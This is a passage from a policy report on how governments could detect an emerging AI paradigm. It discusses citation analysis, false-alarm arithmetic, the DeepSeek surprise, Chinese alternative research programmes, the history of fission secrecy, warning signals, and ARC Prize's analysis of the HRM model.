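Link prediction suits CETaS's expectation that gains will come from combinations, because it can flag a pairing before anyone has tried it. But it predicts what researchers will work on, which may have little to do with what will succeed. It also can't suggest a concept that has no name yet. In the transformer's case, the relevant pairing was no longer new by 2017, because researchers had been using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in translation systems for about three years.

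### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

All these statistical methods depend on other researchers noticing a piece of work, which can take a very long time. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke et al., 2015) examined 22 million papers from more than a century to study "sleeping beauties", which attract little attention for years and then suddenly become popular. Earlier studies had suggested that such papers were rare, but they had used arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper must be neglected.

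Ke and colleagues replaced the cut-offs with a single number, *B*. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, *c*₀, to its citations in its best year, *t*ₘ. Then they added up how far the paper fell below that line each year:

*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* = 0 to *t*ₘ

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper whose citations rise steadily has a *B* of 0. Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 100 in the next. The line rises by 10 a year, so the shortfalls are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, which add up to a *B* of 450.

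The researchers found that delayed recognition is a matter of degree, with no clear line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the most delayed papers became important in a different discipline from the one they were published in. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data is an extreme case. It describes what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify large datasets, but its citations rose sharply only around the start of this century.

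This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks papers by early citations, because for ten years the paper in the example above would have looked like one that never mattered. A scan limited to AI conferences might also miss a learning method that first appeared in neuroscience or statistics, where evidence for Byrnes's brain-like system would most naturally appear.

However, officials only need to find a dormant paper once interest in it revives, because an idea that no one is developing isn't dangerous. Dormant papers that will never revive must also far outnumber the examples Ke and colleagues found, since they found them by looking back from later success. A scan therefore needs to detect renewed interest quickly. Growth forecasts could do this well if the revival took several years and produced many papers, but they would do it badly if one small team worked quietly on an old idea.

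### Would language models read papers better?

Language models could help with papers that have no citations yet, because they can read a paper on the day it appears. Many foresight specialists already use AI for the early stages of a scan. In a survey for the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), 60% to 69% of participants used it for tasks such as summarising data, scanning and grouping signals. They found it good at gathering material but incapable of true judgement. Officials may find AI harder to use than others do. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), some public-sector workers handle confidential data and have no established rules on using AI with it.

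Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Processing 100,000 papers of 20,000 tokens each with a language model would cost $10,000, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. A government could use the model to summarise each paper and compare it with a watchlist for less than it would pay a part-time analyst.

Judging which ideas will work is harder, but there is some evidence that models can learn to do it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from AI papers had performed better in experiments. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers. On pairs about language processing, it chose correctly 64% of the time, while human experts scored 49%, no better than chance. Across all 1,585 test pairs, it was right 77% of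 the time. OpenAI's o3, without special training for the task, did no better than chance.

The human result matters more to governments, because the judgement stage of a scan depends on experts like these. The study does not show that a trained model could take over the job, because each pair consisted of two methods with the same goal that people had already tested on the same benchmarks. A new paradigm might have no rival with the same goal and no suitable benchmark, and a model trained on past AI papers has learned mostly from the current paradigm's successes. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in this study and may do better. A sensible use for them now would be to look for papers that make surprising claims about learning from very little data and pass those to specialists.

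### How many warnings would be false?

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. How common that thing is among everything examined is called the base rate. Suppose that the literature contains 100,000 research topics and that one of them is a real breakthrough. A filter has a 90% chance of flagging the breakthrough and flags 1% of the other topics by mistake. It then produces about 1,000 false alarms. If an official picks one of the flagged topics at random, the chance that it is the breakthrough is

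0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09%

or about one in 1,100. No minister could act on a flag like that. With an error rate of 5% there would be 5,000 false alarms, and even with 0.1%, which no existing method comes near, there would be 100.

A government would therefore have to examine the flagged topics in stages. In the next example, which uses invented figures, a specialist spends two days on each topic, at $1,000 a day. A laboratory then tests the remaining topics by reproducing the main result and trying it at a somewhat larger scale, for $100,000 per topic. The breakthrough has a 90% chance of passing each stage it reaches, and each stage also lets through 5% of the false alarms.

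| Stage | Topics examined | False alarms left afterwards | Chance that the breakthrough is still included | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software filter | 100,000 | 1,000 | 90% | Small |
| Specialist reading | About 1,001 | 50 | 81% | $2.0 million |
| Laboratory test | About 51 | 2 or 3 | 73% | $5.1 million |

The government would spend about $7 million and end up with three or four topics, with a 73% chance that one of them is the breakthrough. That is cheap compared with what governments spend on science or intelligence. The reading would take about 2,000 working days, or nine specialists for a year. The government may find it harder to recruit nine people who can judge unfamiliar learning methods than to pay them.

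The calculation is generous in two ways. First, it assumes a breakthrough every year. If one arrives every eight years, the specialists will examine about 8,000 false alarms for each breakthrough, and they may stop reading carefully long before it comes. Second, it assumes that errors at each stage are independent. In practice, a specialist may dismiss an idea for the same reason that nobody cited it, as most experts did with neural networks before AlexNet. Horton reports that CETaS also expects automated research to increase the number of avenues people pursue at once. At the same error rate, twice as many topics would double both the false alarms and the cost.

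The most doubtful figure is the 90% for the software filter. It might be realistic for a known approach that is attracting more researchers every month, since growth forecasts are designed to find those. For a single paper that nobody has cited, the chance could be nearer 10%. The later stages would cost almost as much as before, because nearly all the money goes on false alarms, but the chance of finding the breakthrough would fall from 73% to 8%. Hiring better specialists would barely help, since the paper would probably never reach them.

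Checking known candidates is much easier. For $1.2 million, a specialist could spend two days on each of the 575 approaches and combinations on a CETaS-style list, without filtering the list first. This would work well for methods such as LeCun's JEPA, which have names, advocates and a growing number of papers. It would miss any idea that wasn't on the list, so a government would still need to scan the wider literature, and would usually notice a new idea only after other researchers had.

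How much that delay matters depends on when other researchers get involved. In the invented timeline at the start, the inventors publish in month 0 and demonstrate their system in month 30, the first commercial sale comes in month 42, and systems of this kind become dangerous in month 54. Officials need 18 months to respond. If other groups take up the method early and their papers form a visible cluster by month 24, officials have 30 months of warning. If the rest of the field ignores the method until the demonstration, and enough papers take another year to appear, the scan finds it in month 42 and officials have only 12 months.

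## Would governments see work done abroad or in secret?

A scan can find only what researchers publish, in the places where the scanners look. A new paradigm might first appear in Chinese, which few Western officials read, or in a laboratory that has stopped publishing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains good models with few chips, surprised Western governments in January 2025, even though its work was easy to follow because it builds language models and describes them in English.

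### What people knew about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs a hedge fund called High-Flyer. He began buying thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported to Chinese readers in May that the fund had set up DeepSeek to pursue human-level AI. In November 2024, an English-language newsletter on China translated a long interview Liang had given that July. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and said its network designs had started a price war among Chinese developers.

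| Date | What DeepSeek did | Who reacted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Published a design that uses only parts of the network for each piece of text | Specialists |
| May 2024 | Released V2, which was very cheap to run | Chinese rivals, who cut their prices |
| November 2024 | Previewed R1, a reasoning model | ChinaTalk and other close observers |
| Late December 2024 | Released V3, with a paper giving its training cost | Academics, but few journalists |
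| 10 January 2025 | Launched a free chatbot app | The American public |
| 20 January 2025 | Released the full R1 | Investors and governments, a week later |

On 27 January American shares lost $1 trillion, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", Nolan (2025) reported. The next day the president's press secretary said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). Two days later, Italy's data-protection authority restricted the app. By then DeepSeek's V3 paper had been public for a month. An observer quoted in the newsletter From the New World says the paper "was just sitting there" and considers it more impressive than R1.

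### Did governments fail to collect, read or believe?

Governments had no trouble collecting evidence about DeepSeek. Anyone could download its papers, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025) that the White House had been watching the company since about November 2023. Yet The Cipher Brief reports that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

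There is also no public evidence that those policymakers received a clear warning and disbelieved it. OpenAI had told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). That estimate was fairly accurate, since R1 came out four months after the first version of OpenAI's o1. Officials who took it seriously should have expected a rival reasoning model at about that time, though not necessarily a Chinese one.

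V3's low cost was the larger surprise, but an analyst could have worked out how much of it to expect from existing trends. In testimony to Congress, Fist (2025) compared V3 with American models developed about eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on chip time for V3, about a tenth of what those models cost. The cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year, or by a factor of 2.5 over eight months, so DeepSeek had beaten the trend by a factor of about four. That was excellent engineering, and a minister could have received a one-page explanation of it in the first week of January.

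The main failure, then, was in interpreting the evidence and passing on what it meant. Fist blames a lack of technical staff and notes that Washington's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own account of its models. It didn't help that R1 came out on the day the Biden administration left office. A new paradigm would be harder to interpret than DeepSeek, since there might be no American model to compare it with.

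### Chinese alternatives to language models

Some of China's best-known AI scientists think language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, or at least not enough on their own. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects their arguments (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

The bluntest critic is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed its founding in 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Zhu compares progress with language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. He wants a system that learns from little data, takes on an unlimited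 range of tasks and sets some of them itself, rather than a model that needs enormous amounts of data for one small task. Built-in values would drive the system to explore, and would also keep what it learned acceptable to the state. Such a system would clearly be a new paradigm if it worked.

Other researchers draw on biology. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief, precisely timed pulses as nerve cells do. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, also at the academy, suggest improving backpropagation, the standard way of working out how much each connection contributed to a mistake, or replacing it with a method that copies how connections in the brain change. This work is the closest Chinese counterpart to the system Byrnes expects.

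There is much less evidence that any of this works. Hannas and colleagues searched for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models, reviewed 63 and picked out 24 as examples of Chinese work on the models' weaknesses. Judging by the titles, about six describe another way of learning or another kind of hardware, and most of the rest test or improve language models. The CSET team's case against language models, that they have no "reasoning engine", looks weaker now that such models produce groundbreaking mathematics. But the team did show that China has serious research programmes in this area, with state backing.

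The fastest-growing programme is embodied AI, which can learn in simulations as well as in the physical world. China's premier included it in the government's annual work report in March 2025. Hannas, Chang and colleagues found in *China's Embodied AI* (2025) that the number of Chinese papers on the subject rose almost continuously from mid-2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Much of this work would not count as a new paradigm, because it uses a familiar kind of large model to control a robot, as the industry ministry requested in its 2023 guidance. Hannas and colleagues concede that giving AI a body won't automatically produce human-level AI, and that it is hard to tell how well skills learned in simulation carry over to real machines.

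*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a "social simulator" that Zhu's group is building in Wuhan, with a virtual society of millions of people. Officials would use it to test policies, and the AI would learn from the city's activity. The first version was running by October 2024, but hardly anyone outside China had paid attention to it when CSET wrote about it seven months later.

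Wuhan also has plenty of computing power for a method with modest requirements. One of its centres can perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At full speed, it would take about 14 hours to do the 2 × 10²² operations that Byrnes's hypothetical system needs. American limits on chip sales may slow China's development of language models, but they would hardly affect a system like that and would not help anyone detect it.

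China's government has not chosen between these routes. Its five-year plan of March 2026 encourages embodied AI and swarm intelligence alongside large models, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Foreign analysts can see which approaches the government supports, but its spending on the alternatives is difficult to determine, as The Washington Times (2025) noted.

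### How much of this do outsiders read?

Of the 24 papers the CSET team highlighted, 23 have English titles and appeared in places such as *Science* and the main machine-learning conferences. Language is therefore less of a barrier to following Chinese results than to following plans, speeches, funding calls and interviews, which show what a group intends to do next. Nobody has a good count of how much Chinese research appears only in Chinese, partly because the usual databases don't cover both languages well.

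Few people outside China work through this material. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* noted a "near absence" of data-driven studies by American and European observers, especially studies using Chinese-language sources. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues still thought that a handful of analysts who read Chinese, plus occasional goodwill visits, gave outsiders only "a fractional view". Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, stands to benefit from more work of this kind, but the DeepSeek case suggests he is right that outsiders' view is limited.

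Western researchers don't fill the gap either. *China-US divide extends to AI, both in research and real life*, by Zhang, reports that two doctoral students mapped machine-learning citations from 2012 to 2021 and found that Chinese and American institutions formed largely separate networks. A Chinese group could thus have a large following at home while the Western experts whom officials consult have barely heard of it. Bibliometric software would detect that following only if its database included the Chinese papers. Chinese academics and journalists, by contrast, closely follow Western debates about AI and pass what they learn to regulators, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*.

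### China's collectors and American proposals

China has been reading foreign science systematically since the 1950s. In a 2021 study for CSET, Hannas and Chang estimated that about 100,000 people do this work, including collectors, analysts and field operatives, under rules that date from 1958. Chinese has a single word, *qingbao*, for information and intelligence, which may help explain why Chinese officials turn to open sources first. American agencies mostly use open sources to support secret reporting.

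The number of collectors is weak evidence of how well such a system would detect a new paradigm. China's collectors look for technology to acquire, so they can wait until somebody has shown that it works. A government worried about danger has to look earlier. The system doesn't seem to have prepared China for language models, since Chinese companies were still rushing to build rivals to ChatGPT in 2023. Perhaps the collectors reported the early signs and nobody acted, as happened in Washington with DeepSeek.

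There are at least three proposals for an American equivalent:

- CSET wants a National S&T Analysis Center to follow foreign science and technology through open sources.
- The Cipher Brief suggests turning a small office under the Director of National Intelligence into a centre for technology and economic intelligence, with the power to direct collection.
- Fist wants a technical team, possibly at the standards agency NIST, that includes people who have worked on leading models. It would estimate what a foreign system can do from its papers and code, before release.

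Fist's team would have been the most useful one in December 2024, when the papers were already available. If a method had appeared only in Chinese, the team would first need someone to bring it the evidence, so the proposals complement each other. Reducing paperwork for intelligence analysts would be cheaper and would help any of the proposals. According to The Cipher Brief, analysts must complete extensive paperwork before talking to experts in American companies, because their agencies treat these conversations as foreign intelligence collection.

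Experience with Covid also favours open sources. According to Fortune (2023), congressional investigators reviewed classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020 and concluded that the most useful early warnings had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, and that secret collection had added little.

### What governments have set up since

The most relevant new body is the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The US defence authorisation law for 2026 required the Pentagon to create it by 1 April 2026, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The committee's members are senior defence officials, who must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

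The committee's remit would cover a new paradigm, because it includes AI more advanced than any existing system (Apollo Research, 2025) and the law doesn't limit this to language models. Members are supposed to forecast how AI will develop and assess where adversaries are heading, according to Lawfare. But people this senior, meeting four times a year, can't read the literature themselves. They can ask whether anyone is following Zhu's work or spiking networks, and the committee's value depends on whether somebody in the Pentagon can answer. The report to Congress will be the first good chance to find out whether anyone can.

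In Europe, research institutes produce much of the published analysis. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, examined the country's embodied AI policy in 2026. Britain's CETaS has studied AI cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to DIGIT's *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?*, CETaS found early indications of cooperation between pairs of these countries and suggested watching for signs such as talent exchange programmes. These institutes do useful work, but they can't direct spies or embassies to fill gaps in their knowledge.

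### Nuclear fission, from open journals to silence

All of the Chinese work described so far is public to some degree. Nuclear fission is the best historical case of a dangerous discovery that went from open to secret.

In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. That spring Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris showed that each split released more neutrons, which might split other atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had urged Joliot to keep such results secret. Joliot published anyway, and physicists produced about a hundred papers on fission before the year was out.

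Szilard saw what a chain reaction could mean and drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The letter was dated 2 August 1939, but the economist Alexander Sachs could not deliver it until 11 October. Roosevelt set up a committee within days, and its first budget was $6,000. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium. The figure was too low, but it made a bomb a practical possibility. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and sent its findings to Washington, where the American committee's chairman locked them in his safe. A visiting physicist, Mark Oliphant, discovered this in August and lobbied his American colleagues. Roosevelt approved a much larger programme on 9 October 1941, two years after Sachs's visit.

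So the trace was public from the start, and qualified people understood it almost at once. Most of the delay came afterwards, but there was still enough time, because the first bomb test took place 78 months after Hahn and Strassmann's paper.

In 1940, American physicists agreed to stop publishing on fission. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had just helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it, and had published a note about it in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign colleagues had responded. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were building a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin.

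He was right, though the letter may have mattered less than the story suggests. Soviet spies had obtained the British findings the previous autumn, and the stolen papers described work whose existence Flyorov could only infer from the journals.

### Would silence be informative today?

Flyorov's inference worked because physicists normally published everything. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a field conceals a major secret advance, and that such an advance would silence the field 90% of the time. If fields with nothing to hide fall silent only 5% of the time, the chance of a secret advance given silence is

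(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

If fields with nothing to hide are silent 60% of the time, the chance that a silent field is hiding something is only 14%. These figures are invented, but frontier developers are much closer to the second case, because they keep most of their methods secret whether or not they have found anything remarkable.

Silence is more informative when it breaks a habit of publishing. ChinaTalk reported that DeepSeek had committed to releasing all its models openly, so if it suddenly stopped, that would mean more than another quiet year at OpenAI. The same goes for university groups. If a researcher publishes four papers a year at random times, the chance of none in six months is about 14% (e⁻²), so one person's silence means almost nothing. For ten such researchers working independently in a small field, the chance that none would publish in the same six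 months is about two in a billion.

If ten researchers in a small field stopped publishing at the same time, their silences probably wouldn't be independent. All ten might have joined the same start-up, or their university might have changed its rules. An official would want to know about the start-up anyway. Checking for such silences takes little effort if somebody has already recorded who publishes. Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped because he was an expert waiting for replies to his own, but software would need a list of small fields to watch. The check would miss a group that had never published.

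A lack of published research from China is becoming harder to interpret. The Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem* lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" among the features of the country's science system. CNA, an American research organisation, describes how the authorities have also raided consultancies that supplied foreign clients with information about Chinese business. If researchers publish less because of a general policy, the absence of a paper is weaker evidence of a discovery. Western governments can make Chinese research even harder to follow by cutting scientific ties. The Quincy Institute, which favours keeping basic research open, warns that America will see less new science if China becomes the centre of international collaboration.

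### What China's export rules reveal

A government has to name a technology to control its exports. On 16 October 2026 China published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The 14 include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence.

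China's draft export controls would cover installing a model overseas if it contains restricted technology, but would not cover foreigners' use of it over the internet (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A separate rule that took effect the same day requires companies to register some transfers in advance (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

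Exporters file those registrations with the Chinese authorities, so Chinese officials will learn a good deal from them and foreign governments very little. A method that stayed in China would need no export registration. The catalogue is more useful to foreign governments because it is public. Its AI entries now deal largely with models, agents, computing clusters and chips, as one would expect from a country that sees language models as the technology to protect. If a later edition added a method for training spiking networks, foreign analysts would have good reason to ask why. Such an entry would be an unreliable early warning, though, because officials usually protect a technology after it has proved valuable.

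China also makes developers register generative AI services before public launch. By November 2025 the internet regulator had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. A foreign government could look through the entries for anything unfamiliar, but by then the developer would be about to release a product, and a laboratory with nothing to sell would not be listed.

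## Which signals should be watched beyond the language-model developers?

Most of the warning time has gone by the time a product appears on a government register. To learn of a new method sooner, officials need evidence from the years when it exists only in papers, laboratories and small companies. Whittlestone and Clark suggested routinely tracking research attention, benchmark scores and inputs. Paper counts show which subfields are growing. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, show where performance is improving. Inputs are the resources used in research, including compute, data and money.

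Their claim that important technologies "will not come from nowhere" implies that at least one of these measures will change before a new technology does harm. They expected inputs to change first in some cases. In computer vision, for example, companies went from training on millions of images to training on billions, and anyone tracking datasets could have expected better systems to follow. But a new paradigm might reduce inputs. If a method needs a thousandth of the usual data and chips, its inputs will look like those of a struggling research group, and software that flags rising inputs will miss it.

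The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) reviewed the organisations already monitoring AI. Investors and universities published yearly overviews, and small non-profits kept databases of models and accidents, sometimes with volunteers' help. Epoch AI had data on more than 500 models but depended on what developers disclosed. A government could go further by compelling disclosure, receiving trade secrets in confidence, and combining company accounts with customs and export-control records. The institute proposed three pilot projects: a national record of harms from AI, regular data on compute use, and advance notice of large training runs. It also cautioned that a change of architecture could make compute a worse guide to what a system can do.

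Governments have since built mainly the parts that concern large models, such as the EU's reporting rules and the testing institutes in Britain and America. They have made less progress on research attention and on inputs other than compute. In 2026 CETaS was still proposing a standing team to assess emerging paradigms.

### Unusual research results

An architecture-neutral test measures what a system can do without assuming anything about how it was built. The best-known candidate is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, so a system that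 was not trained on text can take the test.

Officials should record each system's size and training data along with its score, because a high score alone would not suggest a new paradigm. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) listed a score of 53% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles for OpenAI's o3, which is a language model. A similar score from a system with a tiny fraction of o3's size or training data would be more surprising.

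Test results come fairly late, since somebody must first build a system that can attempt the puzzles. They would also miss a method that was good at controlling robots but bad at grid puzzles. Tests also become less neutral with age. Chollet and colleagues found that how well leading models reason about a subject still depends on how much their training data covers it, so familiarity with a type of puzzle can raise scores even when the questions are secret. Developers can exploit this by training on thousands of similar puzzles.

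Learning from far less data is a more direct sign of a new paradigm, and it could appear in a method's first paper. Researchers can measure it by comparing how many examples two methods need to reach the same accuracy:

data advantage = examples the old method needs / examples the new method needs

If an ordinary network needs 200,000 examples to learn a task and a new one needs 500, the new one has a 400-fold advantage in data efficiency. Researchers usually publish these figures. But the ratio is easy to inflate by leaving out earlier training or artificial copies of the examples, and an advantage on a toy problem may disappear on a harder one.

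Independent replication helps officials decide which of these claims deserve attention. Other researchers can often check a result within weeks if the code is public, but they can't check it if the methods are secret. A successful replication may confirm a score but not the inventors' explanation of it. Inventors can also make replication more likely to succeed by releasing only the version that works best.

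Robots and games are useful for spotting systems that learn from experience. If a system mastered an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person does, ministers could see why this was important, as they could with AlphaGo. The newest ARC-AGI puzzles test something similar, because the player must explore, plan, remember and work out the goal. Robots are harder to compare because, as Whittlestone and Clark note, conditions differ between laboratories and the equipment is expensive and breaks. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a contest for robots that pick items from shelves, then ended it, apparently because the company was disappointed with progress. A demonstration can also mislead if the skill works in only one game or the developer edits the video.

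### People, money and machines

Senior researchers often know which ideas are promising before others do, so their career moves can be informative. Google bought Hinton's start-up, for example, more than three years before the White House acted. Employers, conference programmes and professional networking sites hold most of the data. But new ideas may come from people nobody is following. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI offered a multimillion-dollar pay package to the students who later founded Sapient Intelligence, a small AI company, and that they refused because they wanted to find a new architecture. No list of senior researchers would have included them, and a rejected offer leaves no public record.

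Investment in a company with no product shows that an investor believes in its method. In February 2026, Sara Hooker, previously vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, raised $50 million for a start-up that aims to build AI with less computing power (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). An official could have learned about her move and the funding from one news story. Investors and company registers have further details. But investors also follow fame and fashion, as they did with expert systems, and founders can exaggerate to attract them or avoid attention by using their own money.

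Large orders for chips suggest that a team is about to scale something up. Chip makers, cloud companies and customs authorities have records of these orders, often months before training finishes. Orders for unusual chips could be even more informative. Relatively few groups buy chips that imitate nerve cells, for example, so even a modest order from an unknown company might be worth asking about. But a team can hide its purchases by splitting its orders or renting machines abroad, and a method that runs on a few ordinary chips wouldn't require a conspicuous order.

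### Silence and confidential reports

Silence from a whole group that used to publish regularly can be a warning, as it was for Flyorov, but a cautious team could avoid suspicion by continuing to publish minor papers.

Confidential reports from scientists could give the earliest warning, because a colleague or reviewer may know about a result before publication. They are also the only one of these signals that could directly reveal what a secretive team has achieved. Leo Szilard needed Einstein's help to be heard in 1939, but a government could make such reports easier by publishing the name and telephone number of someone qualified to assess them.

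Existing whistleblower laws don't quite fit scientists who want to warn about a new AI method. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a 1998 British law that protects people who report matters such as financial malpractice or risks to health, usually to an official body. A scientist who thinks a colleague's method works alarmingly well may have no wrongdoing to report. Rewards might not help much either. Britain's competition authority pays up to £100,000 for information about cartels, but the country's financial regulators said in 2014 that they had seen no evidence that rewards led to more or better reports. Some reports would also be mistaken, and a few might be attempts to damage a rival.

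### The signals compared

| Signal | What it could reveal | How early | Who holds the data | How it fails | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual score on a neutral test | Ability out of proportion to size or training | Around the first demonstration | Test organisers | The method is good at something else | Train on similar puzzles |
| Learning from far less data | A different way of learning | Possibly in the first paper | The researchers | The advantage is limited to toy problems | Leave some data out of the count |
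| Independent replication | Whether a result is real | Weeks or months after publication | Other researchers | The method is secret | Release only the best version |
| Robotics and game results | Skill learned from experience | At a demonstration, often late | Developers and contest organisers | The skill works in only one setting | Edit the video |
| Moves by senior researchers | What experts find promising | Months or years before a product | Employers and conferences | The inventors are unknown | Hire quietly, or for prestige |
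| Funding without a product | Investors' belief in a method | Months or years before a product | Investors and company registers | Money follows fashion | Exaggerate, or use private money |
| Purchases of chips | Plans to scale up | Months before a large system | Chip makers, cloud companies, customs | The method needs few chips | Split orders, or rent abroad |
| Researchers who stop publishing | Possible secrecy | Several months after they stop | Publication databases | There are many innocent reasons | Keep publishing minor papers |
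| Confidential reports | Unpublished results and private worries | Possibly before publication | Scientists | Nobody comes forward | Make false claims about a rival |

### Two imagined discoveries

The invented timeline at the start of the report can show how these signals would work together. In it, inventors publish a method in month 0 and demonstrate it in month 30, and officials have until month 36 to recognise it.

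Suppose there are two such discoveries, a large-scale method that beats language models only when it runs on 20,000 chips and a small-scale method that needs only ten. All the dates in this table are invented.

| Signal | Large-scale method | Small-scale method |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from far less data | Month 30 | Month 0, on a toy problem |
| Independent replication | Month 40, by a frontier developer | Month 9, by a student |
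| Moves by senior researchers | Month 10 | None |
| Researchers stop publishing | Month 16 | None |
| Funding without a product | Month 14 | None beyond an ordinary grant |
| Purchases of chips | Month 20 | None |
| Neutral tests, robots and games | Month 30 | Month 30 |
| Confidential reports | Any time | Any time |

The large-scale method would produce few impressive results early on, much as the transformer's advantage was modest in small models. But the company's hires, investments and purchases would give officials good reason to visit well before the demonstration. The small-scale method gives no such signs, though its cheap experiments can produce evidence early and almost anyone can repeat them. Officials would need somebody who reads technical papers and can tell this toy result from hundreds of others that look just as good.

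In Byrnes's scenario, even that early evidence would be missing, because the method would do worse than a chatbot until near the end. The student in the table would have nothing interesting to replicate in month 9. Apart from a possible confidential report, the first clear signal would come in month 30, leaving officials six months to recognise what it meant.

A long list of signals can also give false confidence, because several may come from the same event. A start-up's hires and investment often appear in one announcement, and officials learn of a paper's test score and data advantage only by reading the paper. Suppose that officials have a 30% chance of noticing each independent source in time. The large-scale method has four sources: technical results, the new company, chip orders and confidential reports. The chance of noticing at least one is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). The small-scale method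 has only technical results and confidential reports, so the chance is 51% (1 − 0.7²). Adding a tenth signal from the same papers would barely change that figure, but it would rise if more scientists were persuaded to make confidential reports.

### Two very small networks

A case from 2025 shows how officials could check an early signal. In June, Singapore-based Sapient Intelligence published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), which describes HRM, a network with 27 million adjustable values, less than a fiftieth of the size of GPT-2. HRM had learned to solve hard Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles from about 1,000 examples of each, and the paper presented it as a challenge to the "established paradigm". It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC-AGI puzzles. Posts about it drew more than four million views.

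HRM has a slow module, meant to plan, and a fast one that works out details. Together they produce a draft answer and a score for whether to stop. If the draft isn't good enough, the system feeds it back in and tries again. Sapient compared the two modules to the way the brain works at different speeds, a comparison that would interest an official who had read Byrnes.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, published its own tests on 15 August. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, in a run that cost $148.50. That was impressive for a model of its size, though well below o3's 53%. On 120 of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it scored 2%, or two or three correct answers, at a cost of $201. The designers of that test treat any score below 5% as probable noise.

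ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to see where the score came from:

- **The two modules.** An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM, so the brain-inspired design contributed little.
- **Repeated drafts.** Allowing one revision during training added 13 points, and allowing up to eight drafts doubled the score.
- **The training puzzles.** HRM had trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not on the answers it had to give. With no other puzzles to learn from, it still scored 31%, so most of its ability came from studying those particular puzzles.
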